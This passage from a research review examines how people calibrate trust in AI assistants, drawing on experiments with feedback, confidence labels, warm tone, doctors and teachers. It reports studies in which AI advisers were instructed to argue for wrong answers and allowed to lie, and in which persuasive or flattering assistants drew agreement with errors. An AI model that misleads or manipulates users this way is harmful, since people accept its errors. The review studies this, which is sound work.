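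Most of the gap probably comes from how sure people were of their own answers. Average confidence on the fifth question was about 21% in Experiment 1 and 95% in Experiment 3. The researchers estimated how often people would switch by chance, assuming that someone with no confidence would switch half the time and someone who was certain never would. Their estimates were about 40% for Experiment 1 and 3% for Experiment 3. With the always-wrong assistant, people therefore switched roughly 20 percentage points more often than chance in both experiments, although the result in Experiment 3 was too uncertain to rule out chance.

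People who don't know the answer have little basis for rejecting an argument, even from an adviser they distrust. The argument itself seems to matter, because only 6% of people in Experiment 3 followed a one-line hint with the same bad record. In Experiment 1, following the assistant was not always a mistake, since it was right on about half of the final questions. But the conversations did not help overall, as students got 51% of those questions right before talking to the assistant and 47% afterwards.

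In Experiment 3, 67% of the people whose assistant had always been right switched to its answer, and all of them gave up a correct answer by doing so. Measured by relative self-reliance (RSR), this group did worse than the people whose assistant had always been wrong, at 33% compared with 79%. They had still learned from the assistant's record, because advice from an assistant that has just been right four times out of four is worth considering. The difference in switching rates, 67% compared with 21%, shows that people adjusted to the assistant's record, but it doesn't show that they made good decisions.

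### Human advisers

In 83% of cases, people adopted or kept the answer GPT-5 argued for, compared with 65% for human advisers. These figures cover all five conversations in Experiment 4, including those where the adviser agreed with the participant from the start.

A good record increased participants' reliance on the model much more than their reliance on human advisers. In the fifth conversation, reliance on GPT-5 was 35 points higher if it had been right four times instead of twice. The difference for human advisers was 6 points and not significant. Participants estimated that the always-right humans and the always-right model had made false statements about equally often, but a good record raised reliability ratings only for the model.

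The human advisers were other participants who had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned, so this result does not mean that people would trust a chatbot over a physicist. Even when arguing for the correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One told their partner that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. Errors like that could easily cancel out the trust an adviser gained by giving a right answer.

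### Trust that starts high

Jones and colleagues found that trust in the assistant was "lost rather than gained", though they had expected people to be wary of it until it proved itself. In the first conversation of Experiment 4, before the advisers had any record, people who disagreed with GPT-5 switched to its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for those who disagreed with a human. In Experiment 1, the half-right assistant's success in changing people's minds fell from 77% to 54% over the first four conversations, and the always-wrong assistant's fell from 56% to 35%. In Experiment 2, where nobody got feedback, the success rate showed no systematic change.

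Users start out relying heavily on an assistant, so those who never learn whether its answers are right keep relying on it. If they started out cautious, they would stay cautious, which would protect them from a bad assistant.

Users may also have gained some trust in assistants with good records. The first conversations in Experiment 4 had mostly true answers, which inflated the measured starting level of reliance. In a fairer comparison that the researchers had not planned, reliance on GPT-5 rose from 74% to 90% after a perfect record. Starting at 74% limited how much reliance could rise.

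The experiments can't show why people started out so trusting. A likely reason is that they had used chatbots before and found them useful. In Experiment 4, 94% of the people who talked to GPT-5 correctly judged that it was an AI, so they could have drawn on their earlier experience with chatbots.

### How far expectations move

Strong expectations can reasonably survive a few failures. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju use a standard formula to calculate how far a person's expectations should move in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026):

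Expected accuracy = (S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

Here p is the accuracy the person expected at the start, c and f are the numbers of correct and false answers she has seen since, and S is how firmly she held her initial expectation, measured in answers. Suppose Ruth expects an assistant to be right 80% of the time and holds that view as firmly as if she had checked 10 answers. After four wrong answers in a row, she should expect (8 + 0) / (10 + 4), or 57%, so she should still think the next answer is more likely to be right than wrong. If she had held her view only as firmly as if she had checked two answers, her estimate should fall to 27%.

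To compare people with this benchmark, the researchers had 240 US adults do three tasks with a simulated assistant. Its accuracy was 30% at finding grammar mistakes, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Participants did 10 rounds of each task, with the tasks in random order. In each round, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer, saw the correct answer, and then said how likely they thought the assistant was to be right next time.

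Their expectations moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under the formula. At that rate, Ruth's expectation would fall from 80% to about 69% after her four wrong answers, instead of to 57%.

*The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a reanalysis of the data by the same researchers, found that 67% of the reports did not change at all after feedback. When a report did change, it changed by close to the amount the formula prescribes. The average, which suggests that people learn at half speed, is therefore a poor description of how they responded to feedback.

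Participants who never moved the slider in 30 rounds had not started out right. Their expectations were off from the AI's actual accuracy by an average of 29.5 percentage points at both the beginning and the end of a task, while everyone else's average error fell from 30.5 points to 21.1. Leaving the slider alone doesn't prove that they learned nothing, since they may have changed their minds by a point or two without reporting it.

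Biswas and colleagues distinguish these failures from one in which people's expectations change but their behaviour does not. The students who followed the always-wrong assistant and later rated it 2.5 out of 7 in a survey may be an example. People may also have reasons to keep using a system they know makes mistakes. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), a study of everyday chatbot users, found that they weighed what the system enabled them to do against the possible consequences of a mistake, rather than deciding whether to trust it.

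People can learn much more when the signal is clear and they see it often. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people predict whether an AI was right in each of 50 rounds. The only useful clue was the AI's displayed confidence score. When the AI was overconfident, the accuracy of people's predictions rose from 55% in the first 10 rounds to 87% in the last 10, as they learned to discount its scores. In the group whose AI was more often right when it reported low confidence, 44% of people failed to learn the pattern, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. Participants got feedback every few seconds for about nine minutes, and few people get anything like that from a chatbot.

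### From one task to another

Participants in the three-task experiment carried part of their expectations from one task to the next. Those who finished one task expecting the AI to be 10 points more accurate began the next expecting 3 to 4 points more. Biswas and colleagues argue that a rational user would have reset completely, because the tasks were unrelated. That standard seems too strict for real assistants, since one that handles one kind of text badly may well handle another badly too. In this experiment, though, the carryover was misleading. For anyone who went from the picture questions to the grammar task, the assistant went from being right nine times in ten to three times in ten, while the screen and the assistant's name stayed the same.

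### Splitting the difference

When the answer is a number, people can respond by degrees to what they learn. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, had 89 people estimate the proportions of blue and orange in a display. In about 100 rounds, participants then saw a computer's recommendation, gave a second estimate, and learned the true figure. The recommendations were very accurate at first, became poor for 20 rounds, and then recovered.

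Most participants seemed to average their own estimate with the computer's. A simple weighted averaging model fit best for 77 of the 89 people in at least one of the two accurate phases, but for only 36 in both. Few consistently gave more or less weight to recommendations far from their own estimates.

| Phase | Average error of first estimate | Average error of recommendation | Weight of advice | Average error of second estimate |
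|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.06 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 1.58 |
| Poor | 2.91 | 5.00 | 0.32 | 2.75 |
| Accurate again | 2.75 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 1.79 |

Participants learned from the change in quality. But if the two sources of error were independent, the best weight on the computer's advice would have been above 0.9 in the accurate phases and between 0.25 and 0.3 in the poor one. Averaging therefore protected participants from bad advice in the poor phase, where their weight was close to the best one. In the accurate phases their weight was far too low, and they lost much of the benefit of good advice.

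They also regained only part of their trust after the computer recovered. Their own first estimates had improved by then, which would justify relying on the computer a little less, but their second estimates had become worse, so they were relying on it too little.

The first round with a poor recommendation came close to a test without feedback, because participants had no confirmation yet that anything had changed. The average weight of advice was 0.50 on that round, compared with 0.59 on the round before and 0.32 over the whole poor phase. The odd recommendation made participants slightly doubtful at most, and the larger part of the drop came after they had seen the correct answers.

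### An earlier experiment on feedback and explanations

Before conversational assistants became the main concern, many researchers expected that people would trust AI more if they could see how it reached its predictions. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared explanations with outcome feedback. The study belongs to this earlier line of research because it used a conventional prediction model, which produced a percentage and could not generate arguments for it.

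The 1,511 participants estimated how likely couples who had met at a speed-dating event were to want a second date, then saw the AI's prediction and could revise their estimates. Some saw charts of the factors behind the prediction, some learned what each couple had decided, some got both and some neither. Feedback on the couples' decisions raised the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations, while the charts had no robust effect. In the conversations with GPT-4.5, by contrast, feedback mostly reduced reliance. The speed-dating model was generally better at predicting than the participants, so they had good reason to rely on it more.

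Yet feedback made their estimates only somewhat more accurate in one of the two experiments and had no clear effect on accuracy in the other. It also made people's reactions more extreme. The share of revisions that went past the AI's prediction rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%. When following the AI made an estimate worse, people gave its next prediction less weight, and their errors grew.

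Part of the problem may be that a single outcome is a poor test of a forecast. If an AI correctly gives each of 10 couples a 70% chance of saying yes, about three will still say no. A user who rates the AI lower after each no is penalizing it for accurate forecasts. Feedback on the canoe question doesn't have this problem, because the water level always falls.

### How far the results reach

The questions in the four conversation experiments were deliberately hard. In a preliminary test, students got 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing, which means many students had wrong intuitions. People would probably resist bad advice better on subjects they know, but they often consult assistants because they don't know the answer.

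The researchers also instructed the models to argue for a set answer and allowed them to lie. An ordinary assistant usually makes mistakes by accident and may hedge or back down when a user objects, which would give the user some warning. The always-wrong assistant was also unrealistic because its unreliability was far easier to detect than that of an assistant that fails once in 20 answers. Students who could not detect the always-wrong assistant's unreliability without feedback would be unlikely to detect it in an assistant that fails only occasionally.

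Participants did not seem able to tell a mistaken adviser from a dishonest one. Those who received feedback on the always-wrong assistant in Experiment 1 rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). The distinction matters because a user who learns that an assistant is weak at physics can still ask it about holidays, but if someone has set it up to mislead her, she should be wary of everything it recommends.

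Participants had only five conversations, each lasting little more than a minute in Experiment 1, whereas people get to know an assistant over months. Nobody earned money for correct answers, and higher stakes might have made people more careful. Each percentage for Experiment 3 comes from 39 to 61 people who made one final decision each, so the margins of error are roughly 10 to 15 points. The effect of a bad record with feedback is clear even with these margins, but a small effect without feedback could have gone undetected. All the evidence on conversations without feedback comes from students at one university.

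### Where feedback arrives in everyday use

Programmers get some of the best feedback. If an assistant writes a function that doesn't run, an error message appears within seconds and usually points to the code. But code that runs may still contain a wrong formula or a security hole that stays hidden for months. Cooks and travellers also discover mistakes fairly soon, such as when a cake sinks or a museum is closed. Biswas and colleagues add grammar checking and facts with citations as cases where users can verify an answer if they make the effort.

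Advice about health, money and careers is harder to learn from. Jones and colleagues point out that the results may come late and depend on many other things. Someone who doesn't get a job can't easily tell whether the assistant's advice on her application was to blame. People may never find out whether advice about personal relationships was good. If an assistant encourages a man to confront his brother and the two stop speaking, he cannot know what would have happened if he had kept quiet.

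Ruth's ibuprofen case is worse because the feedback she gets is misleading. A sore back often improves within a few weeks whatever a person takes. When hers improves, she may credit the assistant and trust it more because of a wrong answer.

A user's own choices also affect what she can learn. If she rejects an answer without checking it further, she may never find out that it was right. Continuing to use an assistant at least gives her a chance to see its next mistake, but if she gives up on it after a few early mistakes, she won't notice when a new version fixes them.

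People therefore learn much of what they know about an assistant's reliability from tasks where answers are easy to check, and they may apply it to other tasks. A programmer whose assistant writes working code all day has good evidence about how well it codes. If her expectations carry over as they did in the three-task experiment, she will also expect more of it when she asks about a lump on her neck, and she may wait weeks to find out whether the answer was right.

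## Can users tell right answers from wrong ones?

A user who knows how often an assistant is right still doesn't know which of its answers are wrong. Suppose Ruth asks an assistant 100 questions about medicines, expects 90 correct answers, and gets 90. Her trust is perfectly calibrated, but if she accepts every answer, she acts on 10 wrong ones.

Knowing the average doesn't help her find the wrong answers. If she rejects 10 answers at random because she knows that 10 are wrong, she will probably throw out 9 right answers and 1 wrong one, leaving 81 right and 9 wrong, which is still 90% right. She does slightly better if her impressions carry some information. With the d′ of 0.42 from her earlier test, the 10 answers she doubts most would include about two of the wrong ones.

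If 90% of an AI's answers are right and a user can't tell which ones, accepting them all may be her best policy, unless accepting a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A sensible, well-calibrated user can therefore miss every error.

### Accuracy with and without AI help

People who see an AI's suggestions may become worse at noticing its mistakes while their overall accuracy stays about the same. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Sampura Research led the project, with co-authors from several universities and the UK AI Security Institute. Many of the questions resembled the work of supervising an AI, such as judging whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it as unsafe, or whether an assistant's message was deceptive.

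For each question, the researchers collected at least three answers from people working alone, three from people helped by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and three from people helped by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short argument. Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. The researchers then compared the most common human answer in each condition with the answer the model gave on its own.

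On the questions that Sonnet alone got wrong, people without help were right 36.7% of the time, and people with Sonnet's help were right 20.6% of the time. Yet accuracy over all the questions hardly moved, from 62.5% to 61.7%. The loss disappears in the average because people with help did better on the questions that Sonnet could answer. Scaled to 1,000 questions, the results for both models work out roughly as follows:

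| Help | Right where the model was right | Right where the model was wrong | Right in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (compared with Sonnet) | 498 of 653 | 127 of 347 | 625 |
| Sonnet's possible answers | 546 of 653 | 71 of 347 | 617 |
| None (compared with Gemini) | 493 of 634 | 132 of 366 | 625 |
| Gemini's smaller questions | 565 of 634 | 80 of 366 | 645 |

People with Sonnet's help gained 48 right answers and lost 56, a net loss of 8. People with Gemini's help gained 72 and lost 52, a net gain of 20, even though they corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes than the Sonnet group did.

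If people are there to check an AI, the losses matter more than the gains. A checker can help only with the questions in the second column, because the model already answered those in the first column correctly. Suppose a perfect referee always picked the right answer when either the people or Sonnet had it. The referee would score 78.0% with people working alone, but about 72% with people who had seen Sonnet's suggestions, because their mistakes overlapped more with the model's. The robot questions show what this could mean in practice. People working alone correctly judged 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's.

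People often chose the wrong answer even when they were also shown the right one. Shi and colleagues used two sets of questions with only two possible answers each, and looked at cases where Sonnet listed both answers but ranked the wrong one first. Raters couldn't see the ranking, yet they chose the right answer only 11% of the time in one set and 16% in the other, when random guessing would have been right about half the time. Sonnet may have argued more persuasively for the answer it favoured, or these questions may have misled people and the model in the same way.

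In one case, a trading program bought shares after getting tips from an insider, then mentioned the tips in its report to a manager. The three people working alone correctly judged that the report was not deceptive. Three others saw Sonnet's arguments, including one that the report was meant to obscure the real reason for the trade, and all three judged it deceptive. They were less confident on average than the people working alone, so they seem to have accepted the wrong answer despite having doubts.

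Shi and colleagues do not claim that the help caused the drop. They collected the conditions in separate studies, and their records don't establish that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also chose questions that models often get wrong. Raters didn't always see the answer the model gave on its own, because on some factual questions it could search the web when it answered alone but not when it helped people. Accuracy fell by 26.3 percentage points with Sonnet's help on one of these factual sets, but rose by more than 30 points with either kind of help on a set about when law and medicine should treat groups of people differently. Still, people corrected fewer mistakes with both models and both kinds of help, which makes a fluke less likely.

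*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, an earlier study by an overlapping team (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues), found no such drop, but little improvement either. It showed people the two most likely answers from GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, on questions where the model was least confident. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI's suggestion was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong, so people benefited mostly by adopting the model's correct answers.

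Users can do better when they have something besides the AI's answer to look at. In a fact-checking experiment with 208 participants, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people used the AI's prediction 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. Participants could open two evidence documents for each claim, and 64% of them opened both every time. Some of the difference may therefore come from participants reaching the right verdict by reading the documents themselves, whatever the AI predicted.

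### Doctors who knew the average

Experts might spot errors that lay people miss. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) tested 223 dermatologists, most of them contacted through the German professional association. The doctors averaged 15.5 years of experience. Each judged 24 cases from images of skin lesions, rating them on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). They then saw an AI's rating and could revise their own.

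The researchers told the doctors at the start that the AI was 80% accurate, and designed it to be wrong on 5 of the 24 cases. The doctors therefore knew its overall accuracy almost exactly, but they did not learn which ratings were wrong until the end.

The doctors were right on 63.9% of cases before seeing the AI's rating and 64.9% afterwards, while the AI alone was right on 79%. Over 5,352 judgments, they gained 133 right answers after correct advice and lost 79 after incorrect advice, so gains and losses partly cancelled out here too.

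Mostly, though, the doctors kept their own answers. Their RAIR was 10.0% and their RSR 85.6%, so they accepted about 10% of the right advice that contradicted them and 14% of the wrong advice. By this count, they could not tell right advice from wrong. They did slightly better on weight of advice, moving their sliders significantly further towards right advice than towards wrong advice, but the difference was small and both averages were around 0.1.

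The measures can give different results because RAIR and RSR count a change only if it crosses a cutoff. For a malignant lesion, the researchers counted any position above 60 as right. A doctor who moved from 64 to 59 therefore counted as switching from a right answer to a wrong one, while a doctor who moved from 20 to 35, three times as far, counted as not changing her answer. The cases with wrong advice were also harder. Before seeing any advice, the doctors were right on 51% of them, compared with 67% of the others. Even allowing for this, they showed very little ability to recognize the AI's errors.

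Küper and colleagues also tested which personal characteristics predicted appropriate reliance. Doctors who were generally more inclined to trust technology trusted this AI more and so accepted more of its advice, which raised their RAIR but lowered their RSR. More experienced doctors trusted the AI less and had a lower RAIR and a higher RSR, though the effect was small. Enjoyment of demanding mental work, interest in technology, and belief in one's ability to master technology predicted neither ratio.

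No characteristic in the study improved both ratios. Those that mattered changed how much advice the doctors accepted, whether right or wrong, so they affected bias rather than discrimination. The finding does not support Lee and See's tentative suggestion that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust. It also suggests that a hospital could not easily use a personality questionnaire to select doctors who are good at checking advice. Sceptical doctors would accept fewer errors but also reject more corrections.

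The doctors judged images without examining a patient, and no one's treatment depended on the result. But *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in an experiment with radiologists. AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, while background information about the case did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own information. If an unclear image misleads both the doctor and the AI, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

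### Knowing one's own accuracy

To decide whether to defer to an assistant, a user has to compare its accuracy with her own. Suppose Ruth and the assistant disagree on a question with two possible answers, so exactly one of them is right. If their mistakes are independent, the odds that it is the assistant are

[a × (1 − r)] / [r × (1 − a)],

where a is the assistant's accuracy on such questions and r is Ruth's. If the assistant is right 90% of the time and Ruth 60%, the odds are 0.36 to 0.06, or 6 to 1, and she should switch. But if she thinks that she is right 95% of the time, the formula gives odds of 0.045 to 0.095, or about 1 to 2, and she will keep her own answer. She knows the assistant's accuracy exactly, and yet she rejects advice that is right six times out of seven.

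*Knowing About Knowing*, by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, tested for this pattern. The researchers had 249 people answer logic questions, see advice from an AI that was right two-thirds of the time, and answer again. After the first six questions, participants estimated how many they had got right.

| Estimate of own score | Final answers right | Switched after disagreement | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
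| Too low | 72% | 50% | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Accurate | 61% | 53% | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Too high | 45% | 32% | 0.27 | 0.27 |

People who overestimated their score switched to the AI's answer less often and missed much more of its correct advice. The researchers connect this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of less competent people to overestimate their skill. On this account, people who don't realise how badly they are doing see no reason to take advice.

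The results have another possible explanation, because people were grouped partly by their scores. Suppose Ruth and Omar both think they got four questions right. Ruth took good advice and got five, so she underestimated her score. Omar ignored it and got three, so he overestimated his. They fall into different groups only because they used the advice differently. Overconfidence alone also doesn't easily explain the overestimators' low RSR, since overconfident people should keep their right answers. But with only six questions, each person's RSR was based on very few cases.

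The researchers then tried to correct how people judged their own performance. In a short tutorial, some participants saw the right answers to four more questions, with explanations of why their own choices were wrong. Among those who had misjudged their score, the average error fell from 1.67 questions out of six to 1.14. But judging themselves more accurately did not reliably help people rely on the AI more appropriately. The overestimators' RAIR rose from 0.24 to 0.36, which was not significant by the study's strict standard. The underestimators' final accuracy dropped from 73% to 55% after the tutorial.

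He and colleagues suggest that the underestimators came to feel superior to the AI once they learned how well they had done. Part of the change may be regression to the mean. Many people who do unusually well on six questions have been lucky, and will do worse on the next six with or without a tutorial. The same effect would make the overestimators appear to improve. The researchers found no significant difference in accuracy or reliance between everyone who took the tutorial and everyone who didn't.

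More recent research suggests that using AI can distort people's sense of how well they are doing. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes a study in *Computers in Human Behavior* in which people who used AI significantly overestimated their success. Similarly, on the film questions in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, people with access to the AI became more confident while giving fewer correct answers.

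This overconfidence can lead to the opposite mistake from the one in the logic experiment. People who overrate their unaided answers will reject good advice, but if they overrate the answers they reach with an assistant, they will see no reason to check them and will miss its errors. A programmer could make both mistakes by ignoring an assistant's warning about her own code and then accepting the assistant's code without checking it.

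Also, self-knowledge protects a user only when she has her own answer to a question. Ruth asked about ibuprofen because she didn't know the answer, and recognizing that would not show her that the assistant was wrong.

### The same mistake under two labels

People can also notice a mistake and not correct it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score. They varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient, and whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human. The experts could then revise the score.

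Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* describes a study of more than 1,300 teachers in Greece. They were more likely to accept an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI, rather than another teacher, had given it. Yet teachers said they distrusted AI, according to Dolan's *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (2026). A questionnaire about their attitudes could therefore have suggested that they would check AI grades strictly.

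The work and the wrong score were the same under both labels, so the mistake was no harder to see when the score was labelled as an AI's. The label must have affected how closely teachers looked or how willing they were to overrule the score. The final grade can't be used to tell which, because a teacher who misses the mistake and one who sees it but defers to the AI both leave the grade unchanged. Either way, a student marked down unfairly by an AI is less likely to get a correction than one marked down unfairly by a teacher, even though a teacher reviews both grades.

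These teachers seem to have deferred to AI, while the dermatologists mostly ignored it. This may be partly because the dermatologists committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas the teachers started with a score that would stand unless they changed it. But grading and diagnosis differ in many other ways, and no one has compared the two groups directly. Chatbot users are usually closer to the teachers' position, because they see the chatbot's answer before working out their own.

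### What users question in real conversations

In these experiments, people knew that their job was to judge answers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* examines how chatbot users respond to answers without being told to judge them. Biswas and Lin analysed 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message, from two collections of English-language conversations. One collection contains conversations that people had shared publicly, and the other contains ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to make available. They used a language model to classify the users' replies.

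About three-quarters of the replies were to a claim or recommendation that someone could verify. In 28.7% of these, the user visibly questioned the answer. Biswas and Lin divide the questioning replies into checking, such as "Are you sure?", and challenging, in which the user says the answer is wrong or proposes a different one.

Users questioned answers far more in some conversations than in others. Among conversations with at least five relevant replies, the tenth with the most questioning were those in which users questioned about 71% of answers or more. This group included 14.0% of conversations that began with a request for technical help, 12.4% of those that began with a search for information, and 5.2% of those about writing. The difference makes some sense, because a user can see that a program has crashed, while dullness in a piece of writing isn't exactly a factual error.

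After challenging one answer, users challenged the next 34.6% of the time, compared with 10.1% after accepting one. About three-quarters of this gap remained when the researchers shuffled the order of replies within each conversation. Most of it comes from differences between conversations, such as the user, the task or the quality of the assistant, rather than from users becoming more alert after catching a mistake. Users also questioned answers at roughly the same rate from the beginning of a conversation to the end, so there is little sign that they grew more trusting or more wary.

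The content of an answer only weakly predicted whether the user would question it. Users more often questioned answers that contained a partial refusal or a disclaimer, while expressions of uncertainty made little difference. The opening topic, the user's aim and the position in the conversation predicted the next reply somewhat better than the features of the answer did, but neither group of factors predicted it well.

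Biswas and Lin did not assess which answers were correct, so none of this shows whether users questioned the wrong ones. If 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong and users questioned 287, they could have questioned all of the wrong answers or none. Choosing at random, they would have questioned about 29 of the wrong ones. A challenge also doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, since the user may be mistaken.

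The other 71.3% don't necessarily show acceptance either. The researchers label a reply "accepting" if the user carries on without visibly questioning the answer, and they point out that the user may have checked it elsewhere. Ruth could read that daily ibuprofen is fine, learn from her pharmacist that it isn't, and return to ask the assistant about back stretches. Her reply might count as accepting even though she had rejected the advice. If she never returned, the analysis would leave out the answer, because it covers only answers that received a reply.

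The labels are also imperfect. A human reviewer who checked a sample agreed with 92% of the labels for challenging, 89% for checking and 81% for accepting, but did not measure how much questioning the language model had missed.

Many users would have had to leave the conversation to check an answer. About 32% of the relevant answers appeared to invoke research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address in the released records. Those records may omit links that users saw. A user who looked up the research and found the assistant was wrong might never have mentioned it in the chat.

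## Which features of an assistant help or hinder calibration?

An assistant's tone, confidence scores, links and warnings can all change how often people accept its advice. But a feature helps calibration only if it reduces reliance on wrong answers more than it reduces reliance on right ones.

Suppose Ruth disagrees with her assistant on 100 questions, and the assistant is right on 50 of them. She accepts 30 of its 50 right answers and 20 of its 50 wrong ones. After the company adds a warning, she accepts only 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones. She now accepts 10 fewer wrong answers but also 10 fewer right ones, so the warning has made her more cautious without making her any better at telling them apart. It would have helped if she had still accepted 29 of the right answers. General caution may still be worth having with questions about medicines, where accepting a wrong answer can do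 far more harm than rejecting a right one.

### A friendly tone

An assistant that begins with "I'm happy to help!" is no more likely to be right than one that doesn't. In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested whether such wording still changes how much people rely on an assistant. They ran three experiments with 50 people each, using the method the paper is named after.

Participants played a trivia game with simulated AI agents. They saw a question and the start of an agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", but not the answer. They could either rely on the agent or say they would look the answer up later. Relying on the agent gained points if it was right and lost points if it was wrong, while choosing to look the answer up scored zero. The points did not affect participants' pay. The researchers based the agents' phrases on those that nine public language models, including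 GPT-4 and Claude 2, had used most often.

In the first experiment, one of two otherwise identical agents opened half of its replies with a greeting. Greetings raised ratings of the agent's warmth by about 33% and of its competence by about 8%, but raised reliance by less than 2%. Zhou and colleagues also report a 30% difference in reliance between participants who judged the greeting agent's competence differently. That isn't the effect of adding a greeting, because these participants all used the same agent.

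The other two experiments kept the phrases the same and varied the context. People relied on moderately confident phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's..." about 5 percentage points more often when the agent was usually hesitant than when it was usually certain. They also relied on such phrases more for mathematics and algebra (58% to 60% of the time) than for philosophy, religion and law (50% to 53%). Developers therefore can't assume that users will respond to a phrase the same way in every context.

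Because nobody saw an answer, the method can't distinguish reliance on right answers from reliance on wrong ones. But a greeting contains no information about whether an answer is correct, so any reliance it adds will probably apply to both kinds.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with complete answers. In it, 199 people answered six factual questions, such as which South American country has the most plant diversity after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were right. The researchers randomly gave each participant either a neutral chatbot or a warm one. The warm chatbot's answers had the same content but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended with a cheerful offer to explore the topic further.

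Yazan and colleagues emphasise that people agreed more often with the warm chatbot's wrong answers than with the neutral one's (p = 0.030). But the estimated effect on right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreement in both cases, so a person who would have agreed with the neutral chatbot half the time would agree with the warm one about 67% of the time when it was wrong and 66% when it was right. These estimates are too similar to show that warmth specifically increases agreement with wrong answers. Warmth seems to make people more likely to agree in general, but this is also uncertain because the effect over all six questions was not significant (p = 0.077).

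The experiment may also understate the effect of friendliness, because participants rated even the neutral chatbot as fairly warm (4.8 out of 7, compared with 5.7 for the warm one).

Participants were free to check the answers, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Neither the assistant's warmth nor the correctness of its answer had a detectable effect on whether they checked. Checking was mostly habitual. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 opened none. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open these pages.

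Opening more web pages did not predict accuracy either. This may be because the researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict or are easy to misread, so a quick search could lead to the same mistake the chatbot made.

### When a confidence score helps

Statements of confidence affected people far more than greetings did. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment on hesitant and certain agents, participants relied on highly confident phrases 95% of the time and on uncertain ones 10% of the time. If people respond this strongly, a confidence score can do a lot of good or harm, depending on whether it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

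Suppose an assistant answers 100 of Ruth's questions, gets 70 right, and marks 60 of its answers "high confidence". Ruth accepts those 60 and rejects the rest.

| How the assistant assigns its marks | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No marks, and Ruth accepts everything | 70 of 70 | 30 of 30 |
| Mostly to right answers | 54 of 70 | 6 of 30 |
| At random | 42 of 70 | 18 of 30 |
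| To every wrong answer and 30 right ones | 30 of 70 | 30 of 30 |

The useful marks remove 80% of the wrong answers and 23% of the right ones. Random marks remove 40% of each, so they fail the test, even though Ruth follows them just as closely.

A confidence score can be well calibrated and still not help the user. In the statistical sense, a score is calibrated if answers marked 70% are right 70% of the time. An assistant that is right 70% of the time and marks every answer "70%" meets this standard, but the user can't tell from the scores which answers to doubt. A score that is always too high can still help if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones and the user learns to discount it, as people did in Li and Steyvers's 50-round experiment.

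In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues compared confidence labels that matched the correctness of advice with labels that contradicted it. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants solved each puzzle alone, saw advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and answered again. The researchers scripted the advice, which was right for 10 of the puzzles. The label matched the advice's correctness for 8 puzzles, with high confidence on right advice or low confidence on wrong advice. It was reversed for 7 puzzles and medium for the other 5.

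Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after advice with fitting labels (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) and by only 2 points after advice with reversed labels (0 to 4). Fregosi and colleagues also calculated odds ratios for the two kinds of mistake, where 1 means people made the mistake as often as the correct choice.

| Mistake | Fitting label | Reversed label |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up a right answer for wrong advice | 0.14 | 0.46 |
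| Keeping a wrong answer despite right advice | 0.54 | 6.29 |

When confidence labels matched the accuracy of the advice, people accepted less wrong advice and rejected less correct advice, so such labels clearly help calibration. Reversed labels made both mistakes more common, especially rejecting correct advice. People rejected most of the correct advice that was labelled low-confidence.

When the researchers grouped the results by high and low confidence instead, the figures were almost the same (0.46 and 0.14 for the first mistake, 0.53 and 5.96 for the second). This suggests that participants mostly followed the label, so how well they did depended on where the researchers had put it. Participants rated advice with fitting labels as slightly more useful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale), so Fregosi and colleagues think people may have sensed when a label was wrong, though any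 such sense did little to prevent mistakes.

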